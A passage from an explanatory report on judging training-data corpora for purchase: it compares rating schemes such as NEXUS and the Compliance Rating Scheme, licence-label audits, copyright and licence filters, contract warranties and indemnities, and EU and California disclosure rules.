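Mistakes also build up along a chain of sources. If the agent found 81% of the sources at each step, it would find only about 66% of those two steps away. The final score is based on the worst values among the sources the agent found, so missing a source can only make a dataset look safer or leave its rating unchanged. NEXUS treats all the information it collects as equally reliable, which Kim and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation. A buyer can't tell from the class alone whether the agent found a clear licence for every source or had to guess. The agent found licence terms for only 8,072 of the 17,429 items, mostly because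 the others had none available online.

The personal data criterion has a more serious problem, because it rewards sellers who don't check for personal data. A dataset scores 4 if nobody can tell whether it contains any, but 1 if it clearly does, and a 1 puts it in C-2, the lowest class. If a seller's careful scan finds real phone numbers, the dataset could therefore drop from A-3 to C-2, when it would have kept its 4 without the scan. Merely planning to anonymise the data earns a 5. A buyer who uses NEXUS should run a scan before accepting a 4 or a 5.

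### The Compliance Rating Scheme

Bohacek and Vilanova Echavarri (2025), in *Compliance Rating Scheme*, propose a simpler rating that is mostly about documentation. A dataset starts at grade G and moves up one letter for each criterion it meets, so a dataset that meets all six gets an A:

- The builder explains how it collected and processed the data in enough detail for someone else to reproduce the dataset.
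- The dataset's terms respect the licence of every item in it.
- The dataset marks items whose permissions are unclear.
- Creators can have their work removed.
- A dated log records every change.
- Each item's metadata gives its source and how long the dataset will keep it.

Four case studies, two on images and two on videos, received grades from B to G. MS COCO, a collection of more than 300,000 photos from Flickr, got an F, partly because it uses some photos in ways their licences don't allow.

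Every criterion has equal weight, so the middle grades are hard to interpret. A set of AI-generated videos based on consenting people got a B because it lacked only the source and retention details. A dataset that failed only on licences would also get a B, although it would be a much riskier purchase.

The accompanying software does not work on text corpora. It reads provenance metadata, a record of a file's origin that cameras and editing programs can attach to images, audio and video. A person could grade a text corpus by hand, but none of the six criteria involves counting identifiers or duplicates. If the members of a rare-disease forum had posted under an open licence, a well-documented copy of their posts could get an A with every name and diagnosis intact. A corpus in which every document occurs ten times could also get an A.

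### Wrong and missing licence labels

Both schemes depend on knowing which licence applies to each source, and the labels on dataset-sharing sites are often wrong. *The Data Provenance Initiative* (Longpre, Mahari and colleagues, 2023) audited 1,858 datasets used for fine-tuning. Annotators working with legal experts looked for any licence that a dataset's creators had given the data, and compared it with the labels on three websites. Between 69% and 72% of the datasets had no licence label on a given site, and 30% still had none after the audit.

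A buyer most needs to know how often a label that permits commercial use is correct. The table shows this rate, calculated from the audit's counts.

| Website | Labelled for commercial use | Audit agreed | Audit found no data licence | Audit found non-commercial or academic terms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub | 519 | 349 (67%) | 112 | 58 |
| Hugging Face | 462 | 176 (38%) | 164 | 122 |
| Papers with Code | 351 | 313 (89%) | 31 | 7 |

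The commercial label on Hugging Face had a precision of 38%, meaning the audit agreed with 38% of the labels that allowed commercial use. Contributors often mistakenly applied a project's code licence to its data. Some of the disagreement is debatable, because the audit counted OpenAI's terms of use as non-commercial, and these may not bind someone who only downloads the text. The figures are from 2023, so individual labels may have changed. Even a correct label depends on the dataset's creators having the rights they claim.

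Kandpal and colleagues used the audit to choose fine-tuning datasets for the Common Pile. In addition to an open licence, they required every original source to be in the public domain and excluded text written by models. These extra conditions address a weakness of the audit, which records what authors say about their own datasets.

In other cases the label may be right but the licence text is missing. In *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain*, Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues (2026) examined 1,015 datasets labelled with the MIT, Apache 2.0 or BSD software licences. These licences require anyone who passes the work on to include the licence text and keep the copyright notices. The full text was missing from 96.5% of the datasets, and only 2.3% had both the text and a copyright notice. Of the models trained on datasets with both, only 28% kept the notice.

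A missing licence file is usually less serious than a wrong label, because the owner can add the file and a label chosen by the owner is still some evidence of permission. A buyer who plans to redistribute the data should still get the file before relying on the label, although Creative Commons licences accept a link in place of the full text.

### From 2.8 billion tokens to 37 million words

Licence detection on ordinary web pages has further problems. Van Oort and colleagues started with a collection, including 2.76 billion Dutch tokens, of web pages that appear to have Creative Commons licences. Software had searched each page's code for licence links and recorded their position, because a licence in the page's header is more likely to cover the page than one linked in the middle of an article.

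The software still makes mistakes. For example, it may apply a CC BY licence to a whole page when the footer grants that licence only for the site's icons. To avoid such errors, the GPT-NL team kept only pages with CC BY or public domain terms in the header or footer. It then dropped sites with 250,000 words or fewer and checked the rest by hand. That left 37 million words, or about 1.5% of the original tokens.

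The other 98.5% included many pages whose licences the team's policy excluded and many sites too small to be worth checking, so not all of it was wrongly labelled. The policy excludes even Wikipedia, because its ShareAlike licence requires adaptations to have the same terms. Van Oort and colleagues accept that the law is unsettled, but assume that a model could count as an adaptation of its training text. A developer with a different legal view could keep far more of the text. A seller who advertises "2.8 billion openly licensed tokens" should therefore also state which licences it accepted and how many sites it checked.

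### EngGPT2's copyright risk score

The filter for EngGPT2's web data checks for signs that a publisher owns the text, rather than for permission. These signs include chapter headings, book numbers, phrases such as "all rights reserved", and web addresses on a list of news, academic and other publishers. The filter combines several of these signs into a risk score and removes records that score above a threshold.

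The choice of threshold greatly affects how much text is removed. About 23.7% of records had at least one signal, but only 1.65% scored 0.5 or more. A threshold of 0.3 would remove 18.8% of the corpus, and 0.4 would remove 5.9%. *EngGPT2* reports both options and treats the choice between them as a policy decision. Without a hand-labelled sample, it's hard to say whether the text scoring between 0.3 and 0.4 is mostly protected books or mostly false matches.

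The filter also can't establish that the remaining text is free to use. Original text is copyrighted as soon as somebody writes it, even without a notice, so a blogger's essay with no copyright line can pass as clean. The filter can also flag a nineteenth-century novel for its chapter headings, and it could rate a page as riskier because of a licence statement that permits reuse. It is a reasonable way to avoid text from professional publishers, who may be more likely to sue, but a "clean" result means only that the filter found no sign of a professional publisher.

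### Warranties, audits and indemnities

A contract settles who bears the cost if the seller's description of a corpus is wrong. A *warranty* is a promise that a statement about the corpus is true. An *indemnity* is a promise to cover the other side's losses, for instance if a third party sues. An *audit right* allows one side to inspect the other's data or records.

Scans are most useful in warranties, because they can replace a vague promise with one that the buyer can test. For example, a seller could promise that at most 1% of the documents in a large web corpus contain a phone number that redaction missed, and let the buyer read 500 random documents to check. No seller can honestly promise that such a corpus contains no personal data.

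The contract then needs a rule for how many failures count as a breach. If the true share is exactly 1%, ten or more of the 500 documents will fail only about 3% of the time, so a threshold of ten is fair to the seller. The same threshold would catch a true share of 3% about 93% of the time, but a share of 2% about half the time. A buyer who needs to tell 1% from 2% needs a larger sample.

Other important warranties cover where each part of the corpus came from, when and how the seller collected it, which licence applies and who has asked for removal. Scanning the text can't verify these facts, so the buyer needs the right to see crawl logs, contracts and removal requests. Outsiders often can't check such material. For example, the GPT-NL model was trained partly on about 25 billion Dutch tokens from news publishers and other partners, and the team will publish only metadata about them.

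Indemnities often have a limit. If a $50,000 licence limits the seller's liability to its price, the indemnity will cover little of a claim for millions. An indemnity also does not remove the buyer's duties under data protection law, such as answering deletion requests.

Audit and liability terms can also work against the buyer. Kim and colleagues consider unlimited liability for the buyer a significant risk, because the buyer could have to pay for the seller's mistakes. They are also wary of giving the seller unrestricted rights to inspect the buyer, since a seller who looks long enough will probably find some small breach.

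The contract should also state what happens to a trained model when the licence ends, because deleting the files doesn't undo the training. Kim and colleagues recommend an irrevocable licence where possible, and otherwise a clear rule on whether the buyer can keep using models it has already trained. Leaving out the duration is also risky, because in the United States either side can generally end a contract at will if it doesn't state how long it lasts.

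These terms barely affect a NEXUS score, so somebody still has to read the contract. A licence that the seller can revoke at any time could force a company to withdraw its product, but it gets a 3 instead of a 5 on a criterion with a weight of 3, which lowers the overall score by only 0.07.

### Public summaries of training data

The EU's AI Act requires companies that offer general-purpose AI models to publish a summary of their training content. The official template, from July 2025, covers public and private datasets, crawled websites, user data and synthetic data. It also covers how the developer respects copyright opt-outs and removes illegal content, but it has no section for identifier counts or duplication rates. The requirement has applied to new models since August 2025, and companies have until August 2027 to comply for older models.

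In *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026) used up to 242 checks to grade each summary they could find in January 2026. They found four, plus a similar document for Microsoft's Phi-4 that may not have been meant as a summary. The Apertus summary did best, with an A for transparency and an A+ for usefulness. The Phi-4 document got a D and an F. They found no summaries from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Mistral, OpenAI or xAI.

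The grades measure how well a developer filled in the form, not the quality of the training data. One person scored each summary and another checked the result, but neither could compare the summary with the private training data. Bria AI got an A for usefulness and a B+ for transparency partly because the template asks relatively little about licensed data, the only kind it used to train its model. A summary can still help a rights holder decide whom to contact.

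Those findings predate enforcement. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict access to them and impose fines of up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The EU's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information to model providers on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

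California's Assembly Bill 2013, in force since January 2026, requires developers of generative AI to post a high-level summary of their training datasets. Developers must list the sources or owners of the datasets, the approximate number of data points, the collection period and any cleaning. They must also state whether they bought or licensed the data, and whether the datasets include copyrighted material or personal information.

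A scan alone may not answer the question about personal information, because the answer depends on a legal definition. California's privacy law excludes much publicly available information, so a developer might be able to answer "no" even if the corpus contains thousands of published office phone numbers.

Both disclosure laws apply to the AI developer, which may be relying on a dataset seller for the facts it must disclose. The developer should get source lists, dates and processing records as part of the purchase, because a single score doesn't contain those facts and the seller may no longer exist when a regulator asks for them.

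### What a score can decide

A bad score can be enough to refuse a corpus, since a buyer can turn one down for almost any reason. Before accepting one, the buyer also needs to know that the seller had the right to sell the text and that there is a legal basis for using it, which a good score can't establish. The table shows what a buyer can reasonably do based on a result alone, and what still requires records from the seller or advice from a lawyer.

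| Result | What it can trigger | What needs provenance or legal review |
|---|---|---|
| High rate of correct email or phone matches | Inspect the documents with the most matches; ask for redaction or a discount to pay for it | Whether the buyer has a legal basis for using the data and must inform the people |
| Confirmed passwords, bank details or patient records | Refuse delivery until the seller removes them and a different detector finds no more | How the seller got them, and whether anyone must notify the people affected or a regulator |
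| No matches | Test recall and read a random sample | Source, sensitive subjects and what people could expect when they wrote the text |
| Many copies, or overlap with the buyer's data | Pay only for new text, using an agreed method and threshold | Whether removing a near-copy would delete a separate record that the buyer needs |
| The same text on other publishers' sites | Set those documents aside | Who owns the text and whether the seller may license it |
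| Class C in NEXUS | Find the source and criterion responsible; remove that source or refuse the dataset | Whether the agent read the terms correctly and whether they bind the buyer |
| High documentation grade | Shorten the list of questions for the seller | Whether the documents are true |
| Open licence label without the licence text | Ask the owner for the text and any notices | Whether the licence covers the data, each item in it and the planned use |
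| High copyright risk score | Exclude the records or check a sample by hand | Whether the text is in the public domain, under licence or covered by an exception |
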